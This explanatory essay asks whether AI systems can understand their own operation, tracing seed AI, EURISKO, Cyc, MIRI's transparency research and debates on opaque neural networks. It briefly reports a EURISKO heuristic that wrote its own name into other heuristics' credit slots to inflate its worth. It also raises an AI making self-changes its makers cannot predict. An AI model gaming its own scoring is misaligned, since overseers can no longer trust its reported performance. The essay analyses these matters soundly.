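# Comprehensible programs, opaque networks and self-understanding in AI

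## What would it mean for an AI to understand its own operation?

An AI understands its own operation if it has a correct model of how it works and can use it to predict what a change to itself would do. This matters chiefly for self-improvement. Engineers improve a machine by knowing what its parts do, and an AI with the same knowledge of itself could perhaps redesign itself faster than people could, or at least in a way that people could foresee. Whether an AI can have such knowledge depends on what it consists of. An ordinary computer program has parts with stated purposes. The leading AI systems of the 2020s consist mostly of very large collections of numbers set by training, and nobody can say what most of those numbers are for.

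### The seed AI

The British mathematician Irving John Good gave the classic account of machines that improve machines in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (Good, 1965). He defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses any person in every intellectual activity. Because designing machines is an intellectual activity, he argued, such a machine could design still better ones, causing an "intelligence explosion" that would leave human intelligence far behind.

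Good's passage, reprinted in History of Information's *Irving John Good Originates the Concept of the Technological Singularity*, requires only that the machine be good at design, not that it understand itself. Good expected the first such machine to be fairly hard to understand. He predicted "vast artificial neural circuitry" whose behaviour his theory of brain-cell assemblies would only partly explain. He declined to guess about later machines, since other machines would design them.

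Eliezer Yudkowsky, an American writer on AI, introduced the idea of self-understanding. The phrase "seed AI" heads a section of his long unfinished draft, *Coding a Transhuman AI* (1998). In a mailing-list exchange the following year, *Re: seed AI* (Yudkowsky, 1999), he said he had coined the term and stood by his description of a seed AI as one that "understands its own source code" and can rewrite it. His correspondent, Rob Harris, had asked what it could mean for a program to "understand" anything, and Yudkowsky sent him a link in reply.

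### One function, written two ways

Source code is the text a programmer writes, in a language such as Python, to tell a computer what to do. Its parts have names, and a competent reader can usually say what each one is for.

The basic unit of a neural network, the artificial neuron, multiplies each of its input numbers by a weight, adds up the results, applies a simple nonlinear function to the sum and passes on the outcome. Lecture slides from Princeton University define it this way. When many neurons are connected, their weights determine what the whole network computes. The weights usually start as random numbers, and a short program, rather than a person, then adjusts them by gradient descent. The program runs the network on examples, measures how wrong the outputs are, uses calculus to find which way to change each weight to reduce the error slightly, makes those changes, and repeats.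 *Deep Feedforward Networks*, a chapter of the textbook *Deep Learning* by Goodfellow, Bengio and Courville, explains that the designer only has to choose a suitable family of functions, from which training finds a particular one.

A very small case shows the difference. "Exclusive or" takes two inputs, each 0 or 1, and gives 1 when they differ and 0 when they match. In source code it takes one line:

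`a != b`

The symbol in the middle means "is not equal to", and that is the whole explanation.

A single neuron with a threshold cannot compute this function. Suppose the neuron forms the sum s(a, b) = w₁a + w₂b + c and answers 1 when s is positive. Then s(0,1) + s(1,0) and s(0,0) + s(1,1) both come to w₁ + w₂ + 2c. Exclusive or needs the former total to be positive and the latter to be zero or less, which is impossible if they are equal. The university course page *The XOR Problem* describes exclusive or as the simplest true-or-false function that defeats a single-layer network. One extra layer is enough to fix it. Write relu(x) for the function that returns x when x is positive and 0 otherwise, and put two "hidden" neurons between the inputs and the output:

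h1 = relu(a + b)
h2 = relu(a + b − 1)
output = h1 − 2·h2

| a | b | h1 | h2 | output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 1 | 1 | 2 | 1 | 0 |

The network gives the right answer on all four rows. With some thought, one can also explain how: h1 counts the inputs that are on, h2 responds only when both are on, and the output uses h1's count but cancels it when h2 responds.

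Multiplying everything that goes into h2 by 4 gives h2 = relu(4a + 4b − 4), and dividing the weight that leaves it by 4 makes the output h1 − 0.5·h2. When both inputs are on, h2 is now 4 instead of 1, but the output is still 2 − 0.5·4 = 0. The output stays the same because relu(kx) = k·relu(x) for every positive k. Any positive number would work in place of 4, and each hidden neuron can have its own, so infinitely many sets of weights compute exactly the same function. A weight of 4 or −0.5 therefore means nothing in isolation.

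Other networks give the same four answers for inputs of 0 and 1 by a different method. For example, relu(a − b) + relu(b − a) tests whether either input exceeds the other, without counting. When both inputs are one half, the counting network gives 1 and the comparing network gives 0. Someone who saw only the four rows could not tell which of the two networks had produced them.

Real training routinely produces this sort of variety. *Understanding understanding* (2020) points out that one can write down the function a deep network computes and read off every parameter, but that the same network ends up with different weights if training starts from different values or presents the examples in a different order. Weights can still be understood in principle, as the one-sentence explanation of the small network above shows. They are hard to understand when there are millions or billions of them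 and nobody assigned the network's parts their roles.

### Degrees of understanding

Three years later, Yudkowsky (2002) gave Harris a fuller answer in *Levels of Organization in General Intelligence*, which grades the ways a model can be tied to the thing it models. A model with a sensory tie reflects what is happening, and one with a predictive tie also predicts what will happen next. A decisive tie lets the system using the model choose between actions by their expected results. A manipulative tie lets the system start with a desired result and work backward to an action that would produce it.

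Suppose someone wants to change the exclusive-or network to compute ordinary "or", which also gives 1 when both inputs are on. A reader who knows that h2 responds only to that case, and that its weight of −2 cancels the count, will see that changing the weight to −1 is enough. The output for that case becomes 2 − 1 = 1, and the other three rows of the table stay the same. A person without that model could also succeed by altering weights at random and checking the table. A successful change is therefore weak evidence of understanding unless one also knows how many failures came before it.

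Yudkowsky applied the same grades to self-knowledge with an imaginary AI called Aisa. Aisa notices when it uses a certain rule of thumb, learns when the rule tends to come up and how well it works, and begins to predict its own use of it. Later it finds that giving some internal process more computing power yields useful thoughts in certain contexts, and it directs power there. By this point Aisa has some self-understanding, which it gained by watching what it does, without reading its own code. This knowledge is real but shallow, because Aisa still doesn't know why the rule works or what would happen if someone rebuilt it.

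For knowledge of the code itself the 2002 paper has a separate scale of four stages, which Yudkowsky called epochs.

- In the lowest, the AI can transform code without affecting the algorithm, as an optimizing compiler does when it makes a program run faster. Yudkowsky did not count this as understanding "in any real sense". Rescaling h2 was a change of this kind.
- At the next stage the AI has simple beliefs about what code is for, and can see what two different implementations of the same data structure have in common. Yudkowsky thought this already out of reach for the AI of 2002.
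- In the third, the AI can connect a measure of its own mental performance, such as how quickly a useful concept comes up, to the particular algorithm responsible, and so could invent and test a replacement.
- In the fourth it can draw an unbroken line from an abstract idea of intelligence, through its view of its own thinking, down to "source code and stored data", and add a new process that contributes to intelligence.

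He cautioned that an AI that can invent can't necessarily improve on the programmers. A young seed AI would at first understand only small parts of itself, and would work on those to meet targets that people had set.

The paper also describes what is supposed to make the later stages special. Yudkowsky called a process weakly self-improving if a constant improver works on a growing stock of material. Human culture is an example, because it has grown quickly while the brains that produce it have stayed much the same. In a strongly self-improving process, the improvements feed back into the improver. Yudkowsky intended his seed AI, defined in 2002 as an AI designed for "self-understanding, self-modification, and recursive self-improvement", to be strongly self-improving.

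### Training code, scaffold and weights

Yudkowsky imagined a mind that designers would assemble from subsystems, so it was fairly clear what its source code would be. The answer is much less clear for a current language model, the kind of text-producing network behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude. "Its own operation" could refer to any of three layers.

One thing an AI could understand about its own operation is its training code, the program that sets up the network and runs gradient descent. Lillicrap and Kording (2019) note in *What does it mean to understand a neural network?* that fewer than 100 lines of code can define a network that learns to recognize objects. The code behind a large commercial model is far longer, but engineers still read it and teach it to one another.

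The finished model runs inside a scaffold, ordinary code that gives it prompts, tools and memory. Users rarely see how much a scaffold supplies. Ahmed (2026), in *Can an LLM Actually Reason and Program about Neural Network's Weights*, had to switch off a language model's tools, connections to outside servers, project files and memory to test it on its own. Even then, the scaffold still gave the model the date, the working folder, the session budget and the account's email address. A scaffold can also use a model to improve itself repeatedly while the model stays fixed, as in STOP, a 2024 system described in PrivacyTools's copy of Wikipedia's article on recursive self-improvement.

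The weights hold what the system has learned. In Lillicrap and Kording's example, a hundred lines of code produce millions of weights, and those weights contain the knowledge of what a cat or a dog looks like.

People can read the training code and the scaffold, and so can a language model that is competent at programming. According to the wiki entry on seed AI at LessWrong, a forum that has hosted much of the discussion of the subject, learning methods such as neural networks have still not given machines the ability to understand their own programming. That claim is now doubtful for training code and scaffolds, and the remaining dispute is mostly about the weights.

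Reading the training code tells an engineer what the computer will do at each step of training, but not what the finished model will be like. To learn that, she generally has to run the training and test the result. Similarly, anyone can read a new sentence in a scaffold's prompt, but its effect on the output depends on the weights, which nobody can read. The readable layers are still very useful to know. Lillicrap and Kording argue that someone who wants to alter a system gets much further with its learning rule, architecture and training objective than with its weights, and an AI could design a better successor by working on those alone. That would be self-improvement in Good's sense, but it would fall short of the understanding that Yudkowsky asked for, since his highest stage includes the stored data as well as the code.

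### Comprehensible to whom?

A structure that is opaque to people might still be clear to an AI. Yudkowsky (2000), in *What is a codic cortex?*, proposed that an AI might have a sense for code in the way that people have a sense of sight. This sense would pick out small features of a program first and larger ones later. Human programmers lack it and must reason their way through code. Lillicrap and Kording doubt that people will ever grasp a large trained network, but they suggest that superhuman entities, perhaps built by future AI technologies, may be able to.

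If an AI could read its own weights and people could not, it might make well-aimed changes to itself while its makers were no better able to predict what the next version would do.

Conversely, researchers with the right instruments may discover things about a model that it cannot report, because a system does not automatically have access to the computations it carries out. In Yudkowsky's example, a person can remember a birthday party but cannot remember their hippocampus, the brain structure involved, storing the memory. Similarly, a language model's weights produce every word of its answer, but they are not part of its input text unless someone puts them there.

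One can understand every step of a computation without understanding the whole. Lillicrap and Kording observe that we have a complete description of a trained network, with every weight and elementary operation, but still cannot say how it tells a cat from a dog. Similarly, a clerk could correctly fill in the truth table for exclusive or, row by row, without noticing that the output is 1 exactly when the inputs differ. People who insist that neural networks are fully understood and people who call them a mystery can both be right, because the first group tends to mean the arithmetic and the second means the function of the whole.

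Ahmed's experiment put a language model in the clerk's position. Ahmed trained small image classifiers of about 125,000 weights each, printed every weight as text, and asked Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 what the networks were for. The model could not run them. Its arithmetic was good. When shown networks whose training Ahmed had stopped after three updates, it inferred that training had lasted about three steps. In a network for CIFAR-10, a collection of small pictures in ten classes, it found that the output weights divide the classes into two groups, which are in fact the vehicles and the animals.

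Ahmed then renumbered the outputs. The model found the two groups in their new positions but misidentified every pair of classes it tried to interpret, apparently because it relied on CIFAR-10's usual label order. It also mistook a satellite image classifier with 99.57% accuracy for one that sorted animal photographs. When Ahmed scrambled the weights until the network did worse than chance, the model's best guess was still CIFAR-10, with 45% confidence. Ahmed concludes that the model combined local arithmetic with its memory of famous datasets. The evidence is thin because it comes mostly from single runs of one model on one type of network. The networks were also thousands of times smaller than even a small language model, so reading its own weights would be far harder for Claude.

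Ahmed was responding to a report by Takehi and colleagues, who make much larger claims for GPT-6 Astra, a model from OpenAI. According to Ahmed, they say the model repaired a failing control network by editing 3.5% of its weights. They also say it raised the score of a language model with 0.8 billion weights on a set of mathematics problems from 7.9% to 48.1% by editing 0.016% of the weights. Ahmed tested a different model and did not test editing, so both sets of results may be correct. But several of the Takehi experiments let the model run code or test the network a limited number of times, and Ahmed points out that an edit that raises a score may come from search, such as changing weights at random and checking the results, and owe little to understanding.

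Lillicrap and Kording set a standard that would be much harder to meet by luck. They say that if we had a proper language for describing what trained networks do, we could use it to write a powerful network directly, as high-level code, without training it. The exclusive-or network meets this standard because anyone who has followed the explanation could have written it.

It is still unclear whether intelligence can take a comprehensible form. Programmers might write an intelligent program by hand, though their attempts have so far fallen well short of trained networks. Someone might instead recover a readable program from a network's weights, where interpretability researchers have found pieces of one. But what an intelligent system has to know may be too large and irregular for any reader to take in. It is also unclear how self-understanding would affect self-improvement. An AI that could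 foresee the effect of a change to itself might improve faster than one that has to try each change and measure the result, unless trying and measuring take so little time and compute that foresight adds little. An AI that understood itself might also be more predictable, provided that people could follow its reasons as well as the AI could.

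## How far have hand-written, comprehensible programs got?

For the first few decades of AI, most researchers expected to write an intelligent program by hand. Allen Newell and Herbert Simon gave the best-known justification for this plan in their 1975 Turing Award lecture. They described a physical symbol system, a machine that stores symbols, joins them into larger expressions, and can create, copy and change those expressions. They proposed that such a system has "the necessary and sufficient means for general intelligent action". They meant this as an empirical hypothesis, which the performance of actual programs would support or undermine.

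If symbol systems are sufficient for intelligence, then some arrangement of symbols and rules is intelligent, and people might be able to write it down. But a computer running a neural network also manipulates symbols, since it stores the weights as strings of digits, so Newell and Simon could be right even if no intelligent program were readable.

Early programs were very readable. Suppose a robot has to fetch a book from a table. In the method described in *Eurisko, the Computer with a Mind of its Own* (Johnson, 1984), a programmer wrote down axioms such as On(Book, Table), At(Table, X) and At(Robot, Y), added general rules about how moving a thing changes its place, and set the computer to prove At(Robot, Book). The steps of the proof also served as a plan, and anyone who read them would know why the robot moved. But the proof was hard to find, because the number of combinations to search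 grew exponentially with the number of axioms. If ten axioms allowed a thousand combinations, twenty would allow a million. Researchers therefore turned to heuristics, rules of thumb about which paths are worth trying.

### "Artificial Mysterious Intelligence"

Decades later, when neural networks were the main rival to hand-written programs, Yudkowsky's *Artificial Mysterious Intelligence* (2008) argued that nobody should want to build an AI without knowing how it works. He recalled a conversation with a man who admired neural networks because they solve problems and nobody knows how. Yudkowsky answered that ignorance is a fact about the observer's mind, so it can't be what makes the network work. He added that people who don't understand their AI have no grounds for expecting it to do anything good. They will also struggle to build it, just as someone who knows only that birds somehow fly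 will struggle to build a flying machine without the concept of lift, which explains how a thing quite unlike a bird could fly.

The essay lists five ways people hoped to get AI without understanding intelligence: running neural networks on a computer as powerful as the brain, waiting for the Internet to become complex enough, programming in a very large number of common-sense facts, copying a human brain part by part, and evolving an AI by simulated natural selection. Yudkowsky granted that the last two would work eventually, given enough resources.

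Yudkowsky included common-sense facts even though each one is readable, because readability wasn't enough for him. He wanted builders to explain, step by step, how their parts would produce intelligence, and he thought the logic programmers could do this no better than the neural-network enthusiasts. He compared them to alchemists, who could not have said why a particular recipe should yield gold.

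Readers on LessWrong have since argued over whether he was also predicting that neural networks would fail. His critics point out that the remark about flight is about what works rather than what is safe, and that he left networks off his short list of methods that would succeed. One critic counters with the Montgolfier brothers, who built a working hot-air balloon while believing that smoke lifted it. His defenders reply that he was attacking the bad argument that networks must work because they resemble brains, and that his main complaint was about safety. He did write that the belief behind all five proposals was "not necessarily false".

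Yudkowsky never flatly predicted that neural networks would fail, but anyone guided by the essay in 2008 would have expected little from them, and that expectation has proved wrong. A reader in *[SEQ RERUN] Artificial Mysterious Intelligence*, a later LessWrong thread about the essay, objected that machine learning routinely produces algorithms that people don't understand and that outperform the alternatives. The success of language models has since supported that objection, but it has no bearing on Yudkowsky's other claim, that it is bad not to know how one's AI works.

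### EURISKO

In the same year, Yudkowsky wrote that EURISKO, a program from around 1980, might still be the most sophisticated self-improving AI ever built. Douglas Lenat, a computer scientist at Stanford University, created it after running into the limits of two earlier programs.

The first, Beings, consisted of about a hundred pieces of code that imitated a roomful of experts, passing requests to one another to write a program together. It wrote a well-known program that learns to recognize arches made of blocks. But Lenat had given each piece of code only the few facts this task required, and he told Johnson that Beings couldn't do anything else.

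Lenat deliberately set no target for his second program, the Automated Mathematician, or AM. He wrote down 115 concepts from set theory, the mathematics of collections, and several hundred heuristics for exploring mathematical ideas, then let the program run. One heuristic was to study the inverse of any interesting function, which led from multiplication to divisors. Another was to look for extreme cases, which led to the primes, the numbers with only two divisors. AM reached its own versions of some famous results this way. But after about 200 discoveries it began to produce nonsense, such as numbers that are both odd and even, and the share of good concepts fell from 62.5% to less than 10%.

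Lenat concluded that heuristics written for sets were unsuited to the number theory that AM had reached. He wanted the program to discover new ones itself, by treating heuristics as another subject to explore. This proved much harder than he expected, as *EURISKO* (1983) explains. AM made new concepts by editing short pieces of code in the programming language Lisp. Lisp is close to mathematics, so a small edit to the code for one mathematical idea often gives the code for another. Changing the sign in x + x, for example, gives x × x, and doubling becomes squaring. But a heuristic took a much longer piece of code, and the same kinds of edit nearly always made it useless or worse.

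So Lenat designed a new language. Every concept in EURISKO is a "unit", a kind of form with labelled slots. A heuristic is also a unit, with its conditions and actions spread over dozens of slots. A small change to one slot usually gives a rule that makes sense, so heuristics could work on heuristics. For example, AM had a rule to try a more general version of any concept with few examples. Applied to a rarely used heuristic, this rule can mean relaxing one of that heuristic's conditions.

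The slots also held a record of what the program had learned. The unit for the energy gun, a weapon in a war game, included these values:

| Slot | Value | Meaning |
|---|---|---|
| IsA | defensive weapon, offensive weapon, physical object in the game | the classes it belongs to |
| InitialWorth, Worth | 500, 100 | how useful energy guns are on ships, out of 1,000 |
| MyInitialWorth, MyWorth | 500, 400 | how useful the unit has been to EURISKO |
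| MyCreator | DLenat | who or what made the unit |

The worth of energy guns fell to 100 because dozens of simulated battles showed that a ship could carry enough armour to make them harmless. The unit's own score fell to 400 after EURISKO spent time looking for analogies between energy guns and other weapons, with little result.

The game was Traveller, whose players design a fleet of spaceships on a budget of a trillion credits. Each ship involves about fifty decisions, and the rules fill more than a hundred pages. Lenat, who had never played the game, entered 146 concepts by hand and ran about 10,000 simulated battles over several weeks while EURISKO adjusted its designs.

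Most entrants at the 1981 national tournament brought about 20 lightly armoured ships, each with one enormous gun. EURISKO's fleet had 96 ships, most of them slow, heavily armoured and equipped with many small weapons. In the first match it lost 50 ships in four rounds and destroyed 19 of the opponent's 20. It won because it still had 46 ships. The fleet also contained a tiny unarmed ship that was almost impossible to hit. EURISKO had learned the value of such a ship from a simulated battle in which a lifeboat survived for many rounds after every other ship was gone.

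The organizers changed the rules for 1982 and published the final version only about a week before the event. EURISKO's heuristics were general enough to produce a new fleet in time, and the program won again. According to Johnson, Lenat then retired it because the organizers had told him they would end the tournaments if he won a third time.

Lenat read EURISKO's results every morning, encouraged the ideas that looked fruitful and weeded out mistakes. He gave himself 60% of the credit for the win and the program 40%, and thought that neither could have won alone. Some sceptics have questioned how much the program did at all, complaining that Lenat did not share its code when asked. Enthusiasts have since found source code for AM, and possibly for EURISKO, in public archives.

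A readable program can still surprise its author. During a run of EURISKO, Lenat noticed that the worth of a new heuristic kept rising, as if the program had found something particularly valuable. The heuristic only searched the pool of new concepts for those with the highest worth and wrote its own name in their MyCreator slots, so it was credited with other heuristics' discoveries. Lenat could work out exactly what had happened, which would have been much harder with a neural network. But he found the problem only after noticing the unusual worth value, since being able to read every rule had not let him predict which rules the program would write.

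EURISKO was worst at changing its control program, the part of itself that mattered most. This program chose a topic, then a task within that topic, then a heuristic to apply. Lenat stored it as units too, so that EURISKO could rewrite it. This also let EURISKO explain to a user what it was doing, notice when a supposedly quick test was taking too long, and suspect an infinite loop when a function ran far beyond its usual time. But changes to the control code "always resulted in bugs", which Lenat blamed on EURISKO's poor grasp of programming and learning.

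After Lenat gave it concepts about Lisp, EURISKO could make some parts of itself more efficient. This is closest to the lowest of Yudkowsky's four stages, where a program speeds up code without understanding its purpose. So although EURISKO had complete access to its own workings, in a language designed to make them easy to edit, it understood very little of them.

There are several explanations of why it went no further. In *Discovery Systems* (1987), Haase concluded from Lenat's work that a discovery program needs a notation whose form is closely tied to its meaning. EURISKO's notation got this quality "partly by design and partly by evolution", in Lenat's words, so a person had done much of the work that the program's creativity depended on. Yudkowsky thought EURISKO lacked insight, the abstract knowledge that lets people skip most of a search.

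Nobody tested these explanations properly. The computer scientist Tom Dietterich called AM a methodological failure for AI because researchers had not done the follow-up studies that would have shown why it succeeded and why it failed. Haase was kinder to Lenat, observing that most AI projects got brief attention and no further study, whereas Lenat had at least gone back to explain AM's problems.

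Lenat concluded that EURISKO's most general heuristics, such as generating possibilities and testing them, had rarely produced anything useful, and that it was usually more efficient to give the program a specific rule for a new situation. He thought the program might have had too little knowledge.

### Cyc

According to *I Heart Cyc* (2008), by the economist Robin Hanson, Lenat concluded from EURISKO that AI programs learn slowly mainly because they know so little, and that a program's design matters less than people think. He believed that a program with enough starting knowledge could ask questions, read, and learn the rest for itself. In 1984 he began the Cyc project to write that starting knowledge down by hand.

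Cyc stores facts as statements in a formal language based on logic. In a slightly simplified notation, a few of them might look like this:

`isa(Rex, Dog)`
`genls(Dog, Mammal)`
`genls(Mammal, Animal)`
`if isa(x, Animal) then mortal(x)`

The first line classifies Rex as a dog. The next two mean that every dog is a mammal and every mammal is an animal. Asked whether Rex is mortal, the program can work backward. Under the last line, Rex is mortal if he is an animal. Under the middle lines, he is an animal if he is a dog, which the first line establishes. These steps are the complete justification for the answer. A reader can also predict the effect of a change. For example, without the second line, the program could no longer conclude that Rex is mortal.

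A small child knows an enormous number of such things, most of them too obvious for anyone to have written down. By the late 2010s Cyc held tens of millions of statements. In a 1993 passage that Hanson quotes, Lenat and his colleague R. V. Guha called content the bottleneck for AI and said that they wrote new code only when some piece of knowledge required it. They thought researchers could get only so far by adjusting an empty architecture.

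Hanson found this reasonable. He acknowledged the usual complaints, including that Cyc relied on logic-like representations, focused too much on answering questions and too little on acting, and kept much of its work private. But he thought any project that size would draw such complaints, and that no other source of machine-readable knowledge came close to Cyc in size and scope. If knowledge mattered as much as Lenat believed, serious AI projects ought to import Cyc's. He also admitted that Cyc seemed to hold only a small fraction of common sense, so there was little reason to expect human-level AI soon.

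Yudkowsky replied that Cyc contained almost no knowledge at all. He proposed replacing every English name in a supposed AI with a random symbol and seeing what the AI could still do. The four lines above would become something like this:

`p(a, b)`
`q(b, c)`
`q(c, d)`
`if p(x, d) then r(x)`

The program can still derive r(a), but nothing in it connects a with dogs or r with dying. Readers had made that connection themselves from the English words. Yudkowsky noted that Deep Blue, the IBM computer that beat the world chess champion in 1997, would play just as well if its English names were replaced in the same way. He allowed that Cyc might really understand the number four and could perhaps check some simple axioms for consistency, but he called the rest bogus.

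Hanson objected that even a person would fail this test. If someone replaced every word a person spoke or heard with a random one, the person could no longer hold a conversation, but nobody would conclude that they had known nothing before.

Language models give Hanson some support here. A model receives each word, or piece of a word, as an arbitrary number, and learns everything else about it from the patterns in which the numbers occur. Arbitrary symbols can evidently support useful knowledge if there are enough connections among them. Cyc's tens of millions of statements may have been far too few, and too rigid, to provide the connections that a language model gets from trillions of words of ordinary text.

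Hanson was less accurate about where the knowledge would come from. In *Shared AI Wins*, written a few days after his defence of Cyc, he called it "pure fantasy" to expect human-level intelligence from raw data and the right mathematical architecture. Language models have come much closer to that than he expected. Yet in the discussion below the essay he also argued that an AI would have to inherit large parts of "the vast human content heritage", and language models do this by training on a large share of everything people have published. Lenat and Hanson were right that content was decisive, but wrong to think that people would have to enter it by hand.

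Cyc can show the statements from which an answer follows, and this remains its one clear advantage over a language model. A language model can also write out reasons, but they may not be what produced the answer. In most other respects Cyc is much weaker. A language model answers questions in ordinary language on nearly any subject, including many that nobody prepared it for, while Cyc is limited to what its developers entered and what follows from it.

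Cyc also shows why Yudkowsky wanted more than readable parts. Although anyone could understand any line of it, nobody could explain how adding lines would eventually produce a mind.

### MIRI's search for transparent foundations

The next attempt came from Yudkowsky's own organization, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit in Berkeley, California. He co-founded it in 2000 as the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence. MIRI works on alignment, the problem of making AI pursue the goals that people intend. Its 2014 research agenda was mostly mathematics. One question was how an agent should reason when it is part of the world it reasons about and has to think about itself.

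In 2017 Daniel Dewey, who then worked on AI risk for the funder Open Philanthropy, published a critical assessment of this MIRI research. He doubted that its theories, even if correct, would apply to the advanced AI systems people would actually build, and he noted that few AI researchers outside MIRI advocated the work. He thought it more promising to have AI learn from people how to reason.

That same year MIRI started a second line of research, in which its staff built software. MIRI (2018) described the aim as "entirely new low-level foundations for optimization", an alternative to gradient descent designed for transparency from the start. Gradient descent has succeeded because it works fairly well on almost any task with a measurable error. MIRI wanted a similarly general method whose results people could understand. It did not try to compete on speed or efficiency, and warned that its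 algorithms would not be classifying images any time soon.

MIRI also looked for parts of thinking that could be transparent without a return to "GOFAI" (good old-fashioned AI), meaning hand-written systems in the tradition of Newell and Simon. In effect, it accepted Yudkowsky's criticism of projects like Cyc. It wanted people to be able to see the thinking itself, whereas Cyc let them read only facts.

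The team wrote much of its code in Haskell, a programming language built around mathematical functions, and often thought about that code in terms of type theory. A type specifies what kind of input a piece of code takes and what kind of output it returns, such as a list and a number. Before a Haskell program runs, another program checks that the types match and rejects the code if they don't. In more powerful type systems, a type can express a detailed property, for instance that a function returns its input list in sorted order, and code that passes the check is a proof that the property holds. This presumably appealed to MIRI because it lets one know something for certain about part of a program without running the whole program.

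Very little else is known about the work. MIRI had decided to keep new research private by default and announced that it wouldn't release the technical details any time soon.

The announcement also bears on the old dispute about neural networks. MIRI wrote in 2018 that humanity doesn't need clear concepts of optimization to reach human-level AI by small steps, because evolution produced human intelligence without any understanding. This is much plainer than anything in the 2008 essay. By 2018, MIRI argued for transparency on safety grounds, because it expected AI built on existing principles to work but to be too opaque to align.

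At the end of 2019, MIRI saw steady progress but was disappointed with the concrete results. A year later its executive director, Nate Soares, wrote in MIRI (2020) that the project had "largely failed", meaning that he and Yudkowsky no longer had enough hope in it to make it their main work. Some staff left, some tried to rescue the research, and others moved on to different experiments. Soares was unsure whether the team had carried out the idea badly, the subject was inherently difficult, or the underlying theory was flawed.

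The three explanations have different implications for comprehensible AI. If the team was at fault, another team might succeed. If the subject is just very hard, people may need far longer than three years, or help from machines. Only a flawed theory would count against the approach itself, and then only against one version of it. Outsiders can't tell which explanation is right because the details are private. Soares also gave a reason for stopping that is unrelated to whether the goal is attainable. MIRI believed that dangerous AI might arrive fairly soon, and the work was going too slowly to be ready in time.

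In 2008 Hanson asked how often powerful insights into intelligence come along. Yudkowsky answered that whether compact insights exist is a separate question from whether a group of a given size will find them in a reasonable time. Lenat's and MIRI's projects are evidence mainly on the second question. They make it look very unlikely that a small group can write a general intelligence by hand within a few years, or that a larger group can do it in a few decades by entering facts. They are much weaker evidence that no readable design exists, since people have examined only a tiny fraction of the possible programs. Yudkowsky and Soares still think that such a design exists. *Intelligence Isn't Ineffable*, an essay on the website for their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, calls intelligence "intelligible in principle" but concedes that decades of research have shown how hard it is to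 understand.

### Cognitive architectures

Newell's line of work continues in cognitive architectures, which are fixed sets of memories and processes meant to support every kind of thinking. Newell began one of the best known, Soar, with John Laird and Paul Rosenbloom in the early 1980s. Soar's knowledge consists largely of if-then rules. When a rule's conditions match the contents of a short-term memory, the rule proposes an action or changes those contents. If the rules don't determine what to do next, Soar works on that as a separate problem and stores the solution as a new rule, which it can use if the same difficulty recurs. A person can read each new rule, though Soar may accumulate a great many of them over time.

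Researchers have used Soar to control robots and simulated pilots. ACT-R, a related architecture from Carnegie Mellon University, serves mainly as a theory of human thinking, and psychologists test it by comparing its response times and errors with people's. These are successes for readable programs, but people still have to supply much of the knowledge for each application, as Lenat did for Traveller, and no such system approaches the breadth of a current language model.

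OpenCog Hyperon, a more recent project led by the AI researcher Ben Goertzel, takes an approach closer to EURISKO's. It keeps knowledge and programs together in one large network of symbols, and its programming language lets a program inspect and rewrite its own rules. Its developers have published mostly about the design, so it is hard to say whether it handles self-modification any better than EURISKO did.

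Other researchers now place a language model inside a cognitive architecture to supply the common sense that nobody has managed to write by hand. The architecture does much the same job as a scaffold, and most of what the system knows is still in the model's weights.

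## Are there reasons why intelligence must be opaque?

Hand-written programs may have fallen short only because nobody has found the right one yet. Or a mind may have to match the complexity of the world, which would make it too complicated for anyone to write or read.

### The contents of minds

Rich Sutton, a computer scientist who helped develop the theory of learning by trial and error, made this case in a short essay, *The Bitter Lesson* (Sutton, 2019). Over 70 years of AI research, he saw field after field in which building researchers' knowledge of a problem into a program helped for a while, but the program then lost to a more general method that used far more computation. Deep Blue won at chess in 1997 through massive search, to the dismay of researchers who had tried to capture how people understand the game. About 20 years later, the same happened in Go with programs that combined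 search with learning from games against themselves. In a speech recognition contest in the 1970s, systems that used knowledge of words and the human vocal tract lost to statistical ones.

Sutton explained this by the falling price of computation. If computing power were fixed, adding human knowledge would be one of the few ways to improve a program, but much more power tends to become available over a period slightly longer than a typical research project. Michael Nielsen, a science writer, objects that Sutton says only what works "ultimately", which could mean in 5 years or in 100. A researcher planning the next decade still doesn't know whether to rely on knowledge, computation or a mixture.

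Sutton also argued that the contents of minds are "tremendously, irredeemably complex" and that researchers should stop looking for simple ways to think about space, objects or other agents. He said these things belong to the outside world and are endlessly complex, so people should build in only the methods that let a system discover them.

English plurals are a small example of what he meant. The plural of "house" is "houses", but the plural of "mouse" is "mice", and no formula predicts this from the spelling. A system that gets such words right has to store the exceptions, and the world contains a vast number of similar irregularities.

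Even so, Sutton's history doesn't show that a successful program has to be opaque. Deep Blue used enormous amounts of computation, but people wrote its code by hand. The essay on the *If Anyone Builds It* website points out that anyone can inspect a piece of that code and see how it relates to the rest. A search program stays equally readable however much computing power it uses, whereas learning adds contents that nobody wrote. Sutton's examples are good evidence that people shouldn't supply those contents by hand, but they don't show whether people could read them afterwards.

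### A few insights or many details

Hanson, the economist who defended Cyc, reached a similar view of minds by comparing them with cities. *Is The City-ularity Near?* (Hanson) cites an estimate that the land around New York was worth 28 trillion dollars in 2006, mostly because of how people have organized the city. Nobody deeply understands why that organization works so well. Hanson thought it absurd that theorists might discover a mathematical theory of cities and use it to design one so good that everybody would move there. He argued that cities work well mainly by "getting lots of details right", and he expected the same of minds, whose parts depend on one another in intricate ways.

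Yudkowsky thought a few deep insights would be enough to build a mind. He and Hanson debated this in person in 2011, and *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (Hanson and Yudkowsky, 2013) includes the transcript. Yudkowsky argued from the size of the human genome, which he put at about 750 megabytes, at least 90% of it probably junk. The remaining 75 megabytes or so have to specify the whole body, so the design of the brain can't be very long. He thought the brain's design was less complicated than the Windows Vista operating system, though it used its complexity much better. Based on how much cognitive science had already explained, he guessed that building a mind would take about ten more insights, each as large as the computer scientist Judea Pearl's work on causality. He admitted this was largely intuition.

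He also pointed to chimpanzees, whose brains have almost the same areas as human brains. They know things that people don't, such as how to fish for ants with a branch, but they don't do better than people in any field of science. A modest change in brain design had apparently mattered more than any amount of knowledge.

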